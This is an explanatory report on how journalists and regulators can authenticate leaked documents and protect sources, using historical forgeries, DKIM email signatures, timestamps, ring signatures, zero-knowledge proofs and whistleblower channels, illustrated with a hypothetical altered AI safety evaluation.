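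The original report listed 14 articles that Radio Liberty had published. Someone deleted references to the broadcaster, changed dates and lengthened the list to 24. The added articles were mainly about corruption among people close to Vladimir Putin, and several were by the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. The changes made Satter appear to be paying for a wide campaign against the Russian government. Russian state media presented the altered report as evidence of an American plot to start a revolution, and other outlets used it to discredit Navalny's foundation.

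Ordinary fact-checking could easily have missed the alteration, because almost all the added articles existed and only their connection to Satter's project was false. CyberBerkut had also posted the report as screenshots, which lacked the original file's metadata. Satter gave Citizen Lab the original, and its researchers published a comparison of the two versions on 25 May 2017, seven months after the leak.

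In an earlier case, a second leak exposed the forgery. In November 2015 CyberBerkut released files stolen from the Open Society Foundations, a grantmaker, which appeared to show it funding Navalny's foundation. A website called DC Leaks later published some of the same files without the changes, and the magazine Foreign Policy noticed the differences. The forgers had also carelessly entered a sum of money in a column for approval dates and left "an" in front of a plural.

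The leak from Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign was much larger. It contained 15 gigabytes of data, including 21,075 emails, according to *The "Macron Leaks" Operation* (Jeangène Vilmer, 2019). It appeared on 5 May 2017, two days before the final vote, and the campaign said almost at once that it included fakes. According to Lawfare's *The Macron Leaks*, analysts could confirm from digital signatures that some of the emails were genuine. Nine spreadsheets also contained metadata from a user with a Russian name, who had edited the files on 27 March in a Russian version of Excel. The metadata did not show what the user had changed, or whether the changes were intentional.

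The campaign's head of digital operations, Mounir Mahjoubi, boasted that staff had forged documents and planted false information for the intruders to steal, according to CSIS's *The Macron Leaks*. A fake in the collection could therefore have come from either the intruders or the campaign. The electoral commission asked the media not to comment on the leak before the vote, and most outlets complied. The leak did little visible harm, and Macron won by 32 points, as the Atlantic Council's *How to weather a hack* notes. But the warning about fakes also gave reporters a reason to ignore the genuine emails.

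### Why checking a sample misleads

Suppose a newspaper receives 1,000 files from inside an AI company, and five of them are forgeries. A reporter picks 20 at random and has a perfect method of checking each one. A given forgery has 980 chances in 1,000 of being outside the sample. If it is outside, the next has 979 chances in 999, and so on. The probability that the reporter misses all five is:

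(980 × 979 × 978 × 977 × 976) ÷ (1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) ≈ 0.90

The reporter will therefore find nothing wrong about nine times in ten. A larger sample helps only slowly.

| Files checked out of 1,000 | Chance of missing all five forgeries |
|---|---|
| 20 | 90% |
| 100 | 59% |
| 130 | 50% |
| 450 | 5% |

Finding no forgeries in a sample of 20 files is therefore weak evidence that the whole collection is genuine. An entirely genuine collection always passes this test, but one with five forgeries passes 90 percent of the time, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.1. The same 20 checks would be excellent evidence against wholesale forgery, because if half the files were fake, the chance of picking 20 genuine ones would be less than one in a million.

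The reporter would do better to start with the files the story depends on, because a forger who wants to cause a scandal has little reason to alter routine ones. If the hypothetical evaluation report were among the 1,000 files, the 12% figure would need its own check, no matter how many of the surrounding emails proved genuine.

### Which methods still work

Generative AI affects the methods that exposed these forgeries very unevenly.

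| What exposed the forgery or raised doubt | Main examples | Usefulness against a forger with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Physical or typographic tests | Hitler diaries, Killian documents | Still useful for old paper, but of little use for a recent digital file |
| Factual errors | Hitler diaries, Niger papers | Much weaker for public facts, still useful for private ones |
| No original | Zinoviev letter | Still a reason for doubt, but never proof of forgery |
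| No traceable custody | Killian documents | Still useful if investigators can question the people who held the file |
| Comparison with an untouched copy | Satter and Open Society files | Still strong if the copy is trustworthy |

Chemical tests can still expose a forged 1935 diary if its paper contains post-war whiteners. But most AI company memos have never been on paper, so these tests cannot be used on them. A forger can also write a memo in the same program and typeface as the company's staff, as was possible before chatbots existed.

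AI has made factual errors less useful for exposing forgeries because it can help forgers avoid them. A chatbot with access to public records could probably have caught the forgers' mistakes about Niger's former foreign minister or the date of Hitler's birth. It could also copy the layout of a genuine letter. Unpublished details are still hard to guess, but only someone who knows them can spot a mistake.

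Honest insiders often have only a photograph or a forwarded copy, and a copied digital file can be identical to the one on the company's server, so the lack of an original was never a very reliable sign of forgery. The chain of custody is more informative, because a forger still has to find people who will claim to have held the file and can answer questions about it. But naming those people to a reporter may expose the source. CBS promised Burkett confidentiality, which would have protected an honest source but also kept outsiders from scrutinizing his false account.

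Comparing a leak with an untouched copy has lost the least reliability as a method. If the evaluation team's own file has 2% where the leaked one has 12%, the difference reveals the change however convincing the forgery looks. But the investigator must obtain the team's file and establish that nobody has altered it. Citizen Lab notes that victims of theft may be unable or unwilling to release their originals, or forbidden to do so. Satter wanted to expose the changes to his report, whereas an AI company accused of hiding a failed safety test has the opposite incentive and may control the only other copy.

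The known cases cannot show how often forgers succeed, because they exclude forgeries that nobody detected. They probably overrepresent careless work and victims who kept their originals. If Satter had lost his copy or decided not to share it, the altered report might still pass for his own.

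## Can digital signatures show that a leaked file is genuine?

A digital signature lets a stranger detect a change to a file without seeing the original. Citizen Lab needed David Satter's original file to find the alterations in the leaked version of his report. If Satter had signed the report, anyone with his public key could have seen that the leaked version was not the one he signed.

Few people sign their documents, but many mail servers sign every email they send, using DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail). Engineers designed DKIM to stop spammers from faking a sender's address, and reporters later found that its signatures could also authenticate leaked emails.

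### How a mail server signs a message

An email is a text file with a header and a body. The header contains the sender, recipient, date and subject, along with technical lines that most email programs hide. The body contains the message and any attachments.

*DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011) sets out a standard in which the sending server computes two hashes. The first covers the email's body, including attachments. The second covers selected header lines together with the first hash. The server signs the second hash with its secret key and adds a line with the results to the header. The main parts of that line are shown below, with values from a 2016 email sent by Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign.

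| Part | Value in the campaign's email | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| d | The campaign's domain name | Identifies the domain that takes responsibility for the message |
| s | google | Identifies which of the domain's keys the server used |
| h | from, date, subject, to, cc and others | Lists the header lines that the signature covers |
| bh | EHIyNFKU1g6K… | Hash of the body |
| b | JgW85tkuhlDc… | The signature |

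The domain's owner publishes the matching public key in the DNS, the internet's directory of domain names. Anyone can look up the key using the values of d and s.

### How to check an old email

A reporter needs the raw message with its full header, which many email programs can save as a text file. Free software then recomputes the hash of the body and compares it with the one in the header. If they match, the software fetches the public key and checks the signature against the listed header lines. Changing even one digit in an attachment makes the check fail.

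The public key needed to check the signature may no longer be in the DNS, because domain owners replace their keys from time to time. But people archive old public keys, and a checker can use one of those copies. The check is then only as reliable as the archive, since a forger could create a new pair of keys and pass the public one off as old.

A valid result shows that someone with access to the domain's secret key signed this body and these header lines. It gives only an approximate date. The sender's software normally writes the date line, and a computer's clock can be wrong. The standard recommends adding a separate signing time but does not require it, and the campaign's signature had none. The period when the domain used the key limits the possible dates, but that period can last years. Google used a single key from 2012 to 2016, according to the blog Cryptography Engineering.

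The signature identifies the domain that signed the message, not the person who wrote it, a distinction Crocker and colleagues made deliberately. An intruder with an employee's password can send email that the server will sign as usual, and an administrator may be able to send signed email from any address on the server. The signature also cannot show that the message is true or that the leaker has supplied the whole conversation. Some servers sign only the first part of the body, which lets anyone add text at the end without invalidating the signature.

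The strength of the evidence also depends on whom the email helps. An AI company is unlikely to forge an email that incriminates it, so its signature on such an email is strong evidence that the email is genuine, unless someone has stolen the key. Its signature on an email that clears it is much weaker evidence. If the company produces an email dated last March in which engineers blamed a failed safety test on a flaw in the test, it could have written the email yesterday, backdated it and signed it with the March key.

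### The Podesta emails

In 2016 WikiLeaks published emails stolen from the Google account of John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign. In one, Donna Brazile, a Democratic official, appeared to give the campaign a question about the death penalty before a televised event. Brazile suggested that someone had doctored the email.

In Errata Security's *Yes, we can validate the Wikileaks emails* (2016), security researcher Robert Graham checked the digital signature on a leaked email and found it valid. When he added "MAKE AMERICA GREAT AGAIN" to the top of the message, the check failed. He offered one bitcoin, then worth about $600, to anyone who could forge an email that passed. He also copied the Clinton campaign's public key into the post so that readers could repeat the test after the campaign replaced the key.

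The signature came from the campaign's server, not Brazile's email provider, so it authenticated the message as the campaign sent it, including the text quoted from Brazile. A person who replies to an email can edit the quoted text before sending, and the server will sign the edited version.

WikiLeaks displayed the DKIM result beside each email, but many of the emails had no signature. A server signs a message as it goes out, so the copy in the sender's "sent" folder is usually unsigned. News organisations still adopted the method. Cryptography Engineering reports that ProPublica used it in 2017 on emails from a lawyer for Donald Trump, and that the Associated Press used it in 2018 and offers its own checking tool.

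### The drive attributed to Hunter Biden

In October 2020 the New York Post published emails that it traced to a laptop left at a Delaware repair shop, supposedly by Hunter Biden, whose father was running for president. In one from April 2015, Vadym Pozharskyi, an adviser to the Ukrainian gas company Burisma, thanked Hunter Biden for the opportunity to meet his father. The newspaper posted this email as a PDF, which does not preserve the DKIM signature. Graham's *Yes, we can validate leaked emails* (Errata Security, 2020) points out that anyone able to export the PDF could have saved the raw message as easily.

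Two weeks later the Daily Caller, a conservative news site, gave Graham the raw message, and Google's signature was valid. *What 'DKIM' Verification Of Hunter Biden Email Proves* (Ford, 2020) explains that this did not show that the meeting had happened. Joe Biden's campaign said that his official schedule included no meeting with Pozharskyi, but could not rule out a brief encounter. An impostor could also have opened the account in Pozharskyi's name. Graham thought this unlikely, because the impostor would have needed to send fake messages in 2015 on the off chance that someone would leak them before a future election.

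The Washington Post later had two experts examine a copy of the whole drive, which contained almost 129,000 emails, according to the Star Tribune's *2 experts used email headers to determine veracity*. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, verified 1,828 emails (about 1.4 percent) with help from students, and Jake Williams, a forensics expert, verified nearly 22,000 (about 17 percent), according to *Here's how The Post analyzed Hunter Biden's laptop* (Timberg, Viser and Hamburger, 2022). Much of the difference came from email software that had altered messages with attachments when it saved them. Williams used a program to undo those changes, and more signatures then matched.

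Most of the remaining emails had no signature that either expert could verify. One of these was a widely reported message that seemed to refer to Joe Biden as "the big guy". The experts also warned that hackers could have faked Burisma's signatures if they had broken into its servers, as a security company said they had. They thought it much less likely that hackers had done the same to Google.

The drive's history made other checks difficult. According to extracts from the Post's article in emptywheel's *What that Report Purportedly Authenticating the “Hunter Biden” “Laptop” Really Said* (2022), people other than Hunter Biden had written files to the drive, some of them long after the FBI had taken the laptop. Repeated handling had also deleted logs that might have revealed tampering. Williams found no evidence of tampering but noted that much of the evidence needed to detect it was missing.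 A separate analysis of another copy, commissioned by CBS News, found no sign of tampering and no files added after April 2019, when the laptop reportedly reached the shop.

The lack of a valid signature is only weak evidence that an email is fake. Suppose 17 percent of the genuine emails in a collection have valid signatures and none of the forgeries do. Then 83 percent of genuine emails lack a valid signature, compared with all forgeries, so finding that an email lacks one lowers a 50 percent probability that it is genuine to 45 percent. The evidence for forgery is stronger if the leaker has the raw message as its recipient received it and the sender's domain signed all its email at the time.

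### Should old emails stay verifiable?

Green had argued in a 2020 post on Cryptography Engineering that email providers should prevent anyone from using DKIM this way. He wrote that DKIM needs to work only for the hours or days it takes an email to arrive, but the signature lasts much longer, which lets thieves prove that stolen emails are genuine when they blackmail the owner or publish them. He added that Google's customers had not asked for this, and that people who want to sign their emails permanently can use other tools.

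Green proposed that Google replace its signing keys every few weeks and publish the old secret ones. Anyone could then forge an old Google email with a valid signature, so the signature would no longer show that the email was genuine. Green also raised the possibility that hackers had already stolen some old keys, which would let them forge emails that other people would believe.

Some readers objected in the comments. One saw no evidence that DKIM had led to more thefts and argued that it also protects people from blackmail with forged emails. Another said the public benefits from knowing whether an email really came from a politician's account. A commenter who claimed to be one of DKIM's authors called its lasting signatures "a nice accident" and said companies find them useful in employee misconduct cases.

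Publishing old keys would protect many private people from thieves, but it would also weaken honest leaks. If an AI company's employee came forward with a signed email after a year, the signature would no longer show that the email was genuine, because anyone could have forged it with the published key. Regulators and courts would lose less than journalists, because they can often order the company to produce its own copy. Green conceded that an email timestamped before the key's publication would remain verifiable. But an insider would have to get the timestamp before then, and many people do not know when they receive an important email that they will become whistleblowers.

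### What an insider could show with the evaluation report

A DKIM signature on the evaluation team's email would normally cover the attached PDF, so changing a figure in the PDF from 2% to 12% would break the signature. But Crocker and colleagues require a server to sign a message only before it leaves the domain, and an email between coworkers may never leave it, so it may not be signed. If the team also sent the report to an outside contractor, the contractor's copy is more likely to have a signature.

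An employee could get a signature by forwarding the email to a private account. The signature would show that someone with access to a company account sent this exact PDF, which is good evidence that the source is an insider. But the employee could have edited the PDF before forwarding it, so the signature would not show that the evaluation team wrote the report. The company's mail logs would also record who sent the email.

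An original signed email can expose the employee who received it. An ordinary DKIM check needs every signed line intact, so if the signature covers the "to" line, deleting the employee's address from that line makes the check fail. Some cryptographic proofs can hide a name without this problem.

Many insiders will have only a PDF, a screenshot or an exported chat. Companies usually store internal chats and wiki pages without a signature that outsiders can check. A screenshot of a team's chat channel might be genuine, but anyone with an image editor could have made it.

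### Proving that a file existed by a certain date

A trusted timestamp can show that an unsigned file existed by a certain time. The employee computes the file's hash and sends only the hash to a timestamping service. The service adds the time, signs the two together and returns the result. Anyone who later receives the file and its timestamp can recompute the hash and check the service's signature. Some services also record hashes in a blockchain, a public ledger with copies on many computers, which makes it very hard for a single organisation to backdate an entry.

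The timestamp proves that the file existed by that date, but not who wrote it, and a forger can timestamp a fake just as easily. A timestamp is most useful when the file contains information that became public only later. Suppose the employee timestamps the evaluation report on the day it arrives, and the report includes a test score that the company publishes two weeks later. A hoaxer could not have copied the score from the announcement and would have had to guess it.

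A hoaxer could timestamp many versions and reveal only the one that turned out to be right. If a score has 1,000 equally likely values, 50 versions give the hoaxer a 5 percent chance of having the correct one. If the report contains two such unrelated scores, there are a million combinations, and the chance falls to 0.005 percent. Real scores are easier to predict than this, so a reporter should look for several details that no outsider could have estimated.

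The timestamping service learns nothing about the file from its hash, but an employer may notice the request if the employee sends it from a work computer. Removing a name from the file later would change its hash, so the timestamp would no longer match. The employee can reduce this problem by timestamping each page separately and disclosing only the pages that are safe to share.

### Proving what a website displayed

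If the evaluation team also posted its result on the company's wiki, the employee's browser received the page through an encrypted connection. The browser first checks the site's certificate to confirm that it is connected to the right server. The browser and server then protect the data with secret keys that they share. The employee could use those keys to fabricate a reply from the server, so a saved record of an ordinary session proves little to anyone else.

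TLSNotary, an open-source system, adds a third party, called a notary, to the session. The employee's computer and the notary each hold part of the browser's session keys and carry out the calculations together, so the employee cannot fabricate a reply alone. The notary does not see the page. After the employee's computer has locked in a record of what it received, the notary signs that record, and the employee can then reveal selected parts. In some related designs, the third party instead relays the encrypted traffic and keeps a record of it.

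The result shows that the company's server sent those words during that session, but not that they were true or had been on the page for long. An employee with permission to edit the wiki could change 2% to 12%, record the page and change it back. Proving the contents of the page's edit history as well would make this trick easier to detect.

Readers also have to trust that the notary did not conspire with the source. A reporter who acts as the notary can remove that doubt for the newsroom but not for the public. The method works only during a live session, so it cannot authenticate a screenshot taken earlier. It also puts the source at risk, because the company may record who opened the page. Many internal sites work only on company laptops, where an employee may be unable to install the software without being noticed.

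### Signed photographs and recordings

Content Credentials, the signed records of a file's origin and edits, follow a standard called C2PA. A camera or editing program stores a hash of the file's content in the record, then signs the record. To check the file, software confirms that the hash matches and that the signer's certificate comes from a trusted authority. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, 2026) points out that taking a screenshot or uploading the file to social media can remove the record. Missing credentials are therefore not a sign of forgery.

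A camera can also sign something false. In 2025 Nikon introduced Content Credentials for its Z6III camera. A user soon showed that the camera's multiple-exposure mode could combine a new shot with an existing picture that had no credentials, and that the camera would sign the result as an authentic photograph. The user did this without breaking the cryptography or stealing a key. Nikon suspended the service in September and revoked the certificates it had issued, including those used by honest photographers.

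A signed photograph of the evaluation report would show that a particular kind of camera had photographed a page or screen with 12% on it, but the page could still be a forgery. Credentials would be more useful for a recording of a manager telling staff to hide the result, because they could reveal later edits to the file. But a device can sign a recording of a cloned voice played through a loudspeaker. The credentials may also contain information that helps the company identify the source.

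### What happens if old signatures become forgeable

All these signatures are secure only if it is hard to work out the secret key from the public one. In 2012 Zachary Harris, a security researcher, showed that Google and several other companies were using DKIM keys so short that rented computers could crack them within hours. He forged emails from Google's founders to prove it, and Google switched to longer keys.

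On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each company had discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography used to secure the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so they existed before the companies found them. The companies said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The statement did not name the affected algorithms or mention signatures, so it is not evidence that DKIM is broken.

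If the weaknesses do extend to the signatures on old emails, someone who knew how to exploit them could work out a retired key and use it to sign a new email with an old date. The forgery would pass the same check as a genuine email. The effect would be similar to that of Green's proposal, except that only a few people could make the forgeries and everyone else might still trust the signatures.

An earlier timestamp would help by showing that the signed email existed before a forger could have used the weakness. Nobody outside the companies can say how early the timestamp must be, because Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their exact discovery timelines and someone else could have found the same weaknesses first. The timestamping service's signature might also rely on vulnerable mathematics. A hash of the email printed in a newspaper at the time would avoid that problem, provided the hash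 method remained secure.

News organisations with archives of leaked emails can still timestamp them with a service that uses the post-quantum standards. They can list the hashes of all the files, compute one hash of the list and timestamp that. This cannot rule out forgeries already in the archive, but it would protect the emails from the suspicion that someone forged them later.

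## Can an insider prove access without revealing a name?

The best evidence that a source is genuine is often a detail that few people could know, but the company may be able to list those people and so narrow down who the source is. A reporter who insists on a name may avoid being fooled by a hoaxer but may also lose honest sources.

In *How to Leak a Secret* (2001), the cryptographers Rivest, Shamir and Tauman imagine a cabinet member who wants to tell a journalist about the prime minister's escapades. An ordinary digital signature would reveal who sent the message, but an unsigned message sent through an anonymising service would give the journalist no reason to believe it came from the cabinet.

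### Signing as one of a group

A ring signature shows that someone in a chosen group signed a message without revealing who. The signer needs only their own secret key and the other members' public keys, so the others do not have to agree or even know they were included.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe work at an AI company, and Ben wants to sign a message about a failed safety test. Each has an operation that anyone can apply to a number but only its owner can undo. In the toy version below, Ana's operation cubes a number, Ben's raises it to the seventh power and Chloe's raises it to the ninth. All numbers run from 0 to 32, and any larger result is replaced by its remainder after division by 33, so 37 becomes 4. Anyone could undo these operations by trying all 33 numbers, but real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, which leaves too many to try.

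Ben's signature consists of a starting number, 4, and one number for each member: 2, 8 and 3. To check it, a reporter goes round the ring, applying each member's operation to that member's number, adding the previous result and scrambling the total. In this example, scrambling means doubling the total and adding 5, which comes from the hash of the message.

| Member | Number in the signature | After the member's operation | After adding the previous result | After scrambling |
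|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 8 | 8 + 4 = 12 | 29 |
| Ben | 8 | 2 | 2 + 29 = 31 | 1 |
| Chloe | 3 | 15 | 15 + 1 = 16 | 4 |

The last result equals the starting number, so the signature is valid. If someone changed the message and the 5 became a 6, the last result would be 11 and the check would fail.

Ben made the signature as follows:

1. He picked the starting number 4, Ana's 2 and Chloe's 3 at random, and applied the two women's public operations to get 8 and 15.
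2. He worked forwards from the start through Ana's row to 29, and backwards from the final 4 through Chloe's row to 1.
3. His own row therefore had to turn 29 into 1, which it does only if his operation gives 2.
4. He used his secret key to find the number whose seventh power gives 2, which is 8.

An outsider could do everything except the last step. But the finished signature doesn't show whose number came last. If Ana had signed and happened to pick 8 for Ben and 3 for Chloe, she would have calculated 2 for herself. For this message and starting number, 1,089 sets of three numbers pass the check, and each is equally likely no matter who signs.

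Rivest and colleagues proved that even an investigator with unlimited computing power cannot identify the signer from a ring signature alone any better than by guessing at random among the ring's members. The protection against forgery is weaker, because it depends on how hard the members' keys are to break. Someone who broke them could forge new ring signatures but still could not tell who had signed the old ones.

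A signer who may want credit later can generate the other members' numbers from a secret seed, then reveal the seed to prove authorship. This weakens the anonymity, because an attacker with enough computing power could search for the seed.

The signer's choice of group determines what the signature proves. If Ben names the few dozen people who received the hypothetical evaluation report, a reporter learns that one of them signed the message, but the small group makes Ben easier to identify. If he names every employee, he is harder to identify, but the reporter can't rule out that the signer is a salesperson who never saw the report.

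The main practical obstacle is that every member of the ring needs a public key that the reporter can link to a real person. Rivest and colleagues suggested that members might already have keys for online shopping, but shops never came to require them. Some software engineers have keys for signing code, but a ring of only those engineers would be small. An employee who published a new key just before a leak would also attract attention.

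### Proving control of a company account

Newer methods avoid this obstacle by using signatures that email and login systems already produce. They rely on a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Generalized Regular Expression Matching for Anonymized Email Verification* (Londhe, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version of ZK Email, a system for emails with DKIM signatures. The user's computer checks the signature in the usual way and produces a short proof that the check succeeded. The user chooses which parts of the email to reveal, and the rest can stay on the computer. On a laptop, the fastest proofs took 3.8 seconds to make, and checking one took about 0.2 seconds.

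Unlike an ordinary DKIM check, this method lets the user hide the recipient's address. Suppose the evaluation team wrote the 12% result in an email to an outside contractor. Someone at the contractor could prove that the AI company's server had signed an email containing that result, without revealing who received it.

An insider can better prove employment with an automatic email from an outside service to their work address, with everything hidden except the company's domain. Usually only the employee, the service and the company's mail administrators can obtain a copy. A signed email from the company is not enough, because companies also write to customers and job applicants.

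StealthNote, a message board for anonymous employees, uses a Google login to show that a poster has an email address at a company. When someone signs in to a website with Google, Google returns a signed token containing the person's name and email address (Lisa A., 2025, *StealthNote*). StealthNote has Google include a hash of the employee's message in the token. The employee's browser then proves that Google signed a token with that hash and an address at the company's domain. Readers see the message and the domain, and can check the proof themselves. On Blind, an older app for anonymous posts by technology workers, the operator sees the user's work address (Guo and Chung, 2023, *Nozee*).

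| Method | What it proves | What stays hidden | Whom readers have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring signature | The holder of one of the listed keys signed the message | Which key the signer used | Whoever linked the keys to real people |
| ZK Email | A domain's server signed an email containing the revealed text | The rest of the email | The sending server and whoever supplies its public key |
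| StealthNote | Someone with an account at the company's domain posted the message | The person's name and full address | Google and the company's account administrators |

The trusted parties could fake a proof or might identify the person behind one. A mail server's operator can make it sign any message. Londhe and colleagues also note that the receiving server sees each email, so its operator could make the same proof or perhaps link a published proof to a user. A company's administrators could create an account for an invented employee, use it to plant a false story, and later expose the story as false. They may also be able to see which employees signed in to StealthNote.

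Even if everyone is honest, the login proof shows only that someone controls an account, so it can't distinguish a summer intern from the head of the evaluation team. Official channels also need to protect a person's identity while checking that they are entitled to report. EU law requires both, but Wechta, Kutyłowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Anonymous Inbox* that existing tools often provide little more than an anonymous inbox or web form.

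### Delivering the message

A proof that hides a source's name is of little use if the internet connection reveals it. Rivest's cabinet member still needs an anonymising service, and so must trust whoever runs it. Agrikola, Couteau and Maier asked in *Anonymous Whistleblowing over Authenticated Channels* (2022) whether a source could stay anonymous without trusting anyone.

Agrikola and colleagues imagined a public conversation in which everyone can see who writes what. The source tries to hide a message in innocent-looking posts, so that anyone can extract it from the whole conversation but nobody can tell who put it there. They proved that no method can make both delivery and anonymity almost certain. This holds however many bystanders take part, and even if the message is a single yes or no.

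The proof describes how an investigator could find the source. Suppose only Ana and Ben are posting. The investigator replaces Ana's last post with random text and tries to extract the message, then does the same with Ben's. Replacing a bystander's post makes no difference, but replacing the source's post may make the message harder to recover. If the difference is too small to notice, the investigator moves back to earlier posts. Once all the posts are random, there is no message left, so the source's posts must have made a difference at some point.

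Agrikola and colleagues also designed a weaker scheme, in which the work needed to find the source grows with the square of the conversation's length. For 1,000 rounds of posts, finding the source takes on the order of a million steps, which is little protection against a company with computers. The scheme also assumes a perfect way of hiding how a program works, and the researchers describe their study as purely theoretical. *Lower Bounds on Anonymous Whistleblowing* (2023) ruled out the two remaining possibilities, weak anonymity against powerful investigators and strong anonymity against weak ones.

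A real source therefore has to rely on someone outside the conversation. This could be a reporter who receives the message privately, or the operators of a network such as Tor, which passes traffic through several computers so that no single operator can see both ends.

### From 3,000 suspects to six

An anonymity set is the group of people who could have been the source. Suppose the AI company has 3,000 employees, and one of them posts the 12% result with a proof that reveals only the company's domain. The post also quotes a sentence that the evaluation team deleted from the report a week after writing it. The company's logs show that 40 people opened the file, but only six of them opened it during that week.

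| Anonymity set | People | Chance that a given member is the source |
|---|---|---|
| All employees | 3,000 | 0.03% |
| Those who opened the report | 40 | 2.5% |
| Those who opened it in the relevant week | 6 | 17% |

The company narrowed the list of possible sources from 3,000 people to 6 by comparing the message with its own logs. Nobody has broken the cryptography, and the proof itself still reveals only the domain.

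The six may not be equally suspect either. If one of them had openly opposed the release, and investigators thought that person five times as likely to be the source as each of the others, they would assign a 50 percent probability to someone who might be innocent. A second leak from the same source would narrow the list further, to the people who had opened both files.

The deleted sentence that exposed the source would also have been a reporter's best evidence, because a hoaxer could not have known what it said. A vaguer post would have been safer for the source but easier to fake.

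AI can make this kind of search faster. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's security team gives news articles to a version of ChatGPT with access to internal documents and employees' messages. The chatbot then identifies files or channels containing the published information and shows who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

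### Marks in the document

A document can identify its source even if its contents do not, for example when each recipient is given a slightly different copy. Elon Musk has said that Tesla caught a leaker in 2008 by sending staff emails that looked identical but had either one or two spaces between sentences, though a biography of Musk gives a different account of how Tesla found the leaker (The Intercept, 2022). An email with 12 such gaps has 4,096 possible patterns, enough to give each of 3,000 employees a different one. Small differences in wording work the same way, and they survive if the leaker retypes the text.

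Many colour laser printers also put a pattern of tiny yellow dots on each page that encodes the place and time of printing. According to the EFF, a digital rights group, the dots were originally for investigating counterfeit money. Some newer printers hide the code by slightly rearranging dots they would print anyway, which makes it harder to see.

These dots became famous through Reality Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). In May 2017 she printed a top-secret report about Russian hacking of American voting systems and mailed it anonymously to The Intercept. The reporters needed to find out whether it was genuine. One of them told a contact in the intelligence community that it had come from Fort Gordon, Georgia, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *The Intercept promised to reveal everything. Then its own scandal hit*. The Intercept also gave the NSA a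 copy.

An FBI agent's sworn statement, *Affidavit in Support of Application for Arrest Warrant* (Garrick, 2017), describes how investigators traced the leak to Winner. The NSA confirmed that the report was genuine and noticed creases in the pages, which suggested that someone had printed it and carried it out by hand. Its records showed that six people had printed the report. Investigators checked their work computers and found that only Winner had been in email contact with the news site. The FBI questioned her at home on 3 June, two days before the article appeared, and she admitted sending the report. A judge later sentenced her to 63 months in prison (The Intercept, 2018).

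Experts decoded yellow dots in the published scan to find the printer's serial number and the date, 9 May. But the affidavit does not mention the dots, and the EFF thinks they may have played no part in the investigation. Fortune (2017) called the traces on work computers a far bigger giveaway. Winner would probably have been identified even from a copy without dots, because the NSA could search its printing records as soon as it knew which report had leaked.

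The Intercept (2017) admitted that it should have taken greater precautions. Its editor also wrote that reporters routinely check documents with the institutions involved, and that this carries some unavoidable risks to the source.

### Letting someone else inspect the original

Publishing an original file gives outsiders the most to check. They can verify its signatures, examine its metadata and compare it with any other copies. But the company can examine the same file, and only the company knows which employee received which version. Retyping the text removes the metadata and printer dots, but also removes most of what outsiders could use to authenticate the file.

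A newspaper can instead show the original to a trusted intermediary, such as a forensic examiner or a lawyer with technical help. The intermediary could confirm that the evaluation report has a valid signature and contains the 12% figure, and the newspaper could publish those findings without the file.

The newspaper may also want to publish a hash, so that it can later prove which file the examiner saw. An ordinary hash could identify the insider if the company had given each of the 40 readers a different version, because the company could compute all 40 hashes and look for a match. The newspaper can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before computing the hash and keeping the number secret.

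Readers then have to trust the examiner's competence and honesty. A second, independent examiner can catch mistakes, but each extra person who sees the file might lose it or receive a court order to hand it over.

Reporters still need the company's response, but they can ask for it without sending a copy of the document. For example, they could ask whether the model complied with 12% of the harmful requests. The company then wouldn't see any creases, printer dots or individual wording that could identify the source, although the question alone may prompt it to audit everyone who opened the report.

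## How can a disclosure channel protect the source while the claim is checked?

Casey Newton recognized the food-delivery hoax largely by questioning the man behind it. A channel that hides an honest source but carries only one message prevents such questioning. A channel can also weaken the evidence if it carries a photograph of a screen instead of the original file, because the photograph lacks the signature and metadata that an examiner could have tested. Insiders therefore have to weigh secrecy against the recipient's need to ask questions and test the file later.

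### Newsrooms and lawyers

Many newsrooms receive documents through SecureDrop, a free software system. The source opens the newsroom's page over the Tor network, uploads a file and receives a random code name. The source can enter the code name on a later visit to read the reporter's questions and reply. The file arrives exactly as the source uploaded it, so an examiner can still check its signatures, but it also keeps any hidden mark that identifies the source. If the source loses the code name or is too nervous to return, the conversation ends.

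Reporters can question a source much faster over Signal, but anyone who gets hold of either phone may be able to read the messages. Setting messages to disappear reduces that risk, though it also deletes a record the newsroom might need in a libel suit. Messaging apps often compress photographs and remove their metadata, so a source who wants to preserve an original should send it as a file.

A lawyer can question the source at length, keep the original file and pass on the answers without naming the source. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accepts anonymous tips this way, and Beri and Baker recommend that an AI whistleblower office do the same. American courts generally treat what a client tells a lawyer as confidential, but a company memo does not become confidential just because the client gave it to a lawyer. The reporter or regulator gets the source's account second-hand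 and has to trust that the lawyer checked the client's job and story.

### Hotlines and government offices

An internal hotline reaches the people who can check a claim fastest. An investigator inside the AI company could open the hypothetical evaluation report and its edit history on the company's server, so the source wouldn't need to supply a copy. But the company also holds the logs of who opened the report, which could help it identify the source. SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, requires the largest developers to offer an anonymous internal channel. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the developer must update the employee who made the disclosure every month and its board every quarter, which makes it harder for a manager to suppress the disclosure.

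The EU's AI Office, which enforces parts of the AI Act, opened its own channel in November 2025. According to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, employees, contractors, shareholders and managers of the companies the office oversees can use it. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page describes a secure inbox where people can stay anonymous while they send documents, follow the progress of their report and answer questions. An official who doubts that an anonymous sender works at the company can at least ask something that only an employee would know. The office's separate complaints tool requires a name and contact details.

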